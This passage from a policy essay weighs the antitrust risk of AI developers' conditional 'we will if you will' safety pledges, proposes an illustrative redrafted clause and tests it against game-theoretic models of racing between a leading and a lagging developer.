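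Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in September (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the companies' public replies to Amodei's essay were part of an unlawful agreement to slow down, but they don't object to each company slowing on its own. A matching clause could be seen as either. Each company publishes its own policy, but "we will if you will" resembles an offer, and a rival's matching policy could look like acceptance.

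A drafter can reduce the antitrust risk by tying the conditions to safeguards and evidence and leaving speed and release dates to each company. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns, but Mondaq stresses that this doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate their pace. The clause should also set minimum safeguards and never maximums. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) recalls that the European Union fined carmakers that had agreed not to reduce emissions beyond what the law required.

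### A redrafted clause

The following wording is an illustration. No company has adopted it, and its figures come from the invented examples above.

> (1) Whatever other developers do, we will keep our published protections against theft of model weights, against our models helping with mass-casualty weapons, and against loss of control over AI agents during tests. (2) When one of our models, released or not, reaches a published capability threshold, the safeguards for that threshold apply at once, whether we are ahead, level or behind. Outside evaluators will decide when a model has reached it, and we will start building the safeguards at least 13 weeks before we expect to need them. (3) While we are ahead and those safeguards are unfinished, we will slow our work on more capable models. We will work at half speed if our lead is seven weeks or more, and speed up in proportion as it shrinks.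 Once a rival reaches the threshold, any lawful industry standard that covers both of us will replace (3). (4) If outside evaluators confirm that a developer ahead of us, or less than 17 weeks behind, has cut comparable safeguards, we will announce it and reduce ours by half as much, never below (1), until that developer restores them. Missing evidence does not count as confirmation. (5) If every developer within 17 weeks of us makes the same pledge, we will donate 65% of any windfall profits from AI. (6) We set our own pace and release dates.

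Paragraph 4 is a compromise between the models. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with a gap of 0.2 and a catastrophe cost of 2, a leader would not answer a racing laggard by dropping to the same safety level of 0.85. It would cut safety by half as much, because it gets 0.54 from doing so and 0.51 from holding still. The laggard would get about 0.01 instead of 0.12, so the threat works. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the same rule only reduces the laggard's gain from 0.3 to 0.1, because the laggard can still win by cutting slightly more than 0.4. Paragraph 5 would remove the remaining gain if everyone signed.

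The clause would still fail against a rival that refuses evaluators. If such a rival saw only a 30% chance that the leader would detect its cut and match it in full, undercutting would be worth 0.68 to it, compared with 0.5 for full safety. A half-sized response would deter it less. When the gap is only 0.05, a cut is worth 0.52, slightly more than full safety, even with a 90% chance of full matching.

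The clause is also weak against small cuts in safety. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if the laggard lowers its safety level only to 0.9, the leader's payoff is 0.68 if it keeps its own level unchanged and 0.66 if it follows paragraph 4. A laggard that expects the leader to keep its level unchanged gains about 0.07 by making the cut.

If no joint standard exists when the rival catches up, paragraph 3 no longer slows anyone, because the lead is gone. Paragraph 2 still requires safeguards, but a rival without the same clause can overtake the company while it builds them. A court might also treat the matching terms as part of an unlawful agreement, even with paragraph 6 in place. And a company that can amend its own policy can remove the clause as soon as it becomes a disadvantage, unless a contract or a law prevents it.
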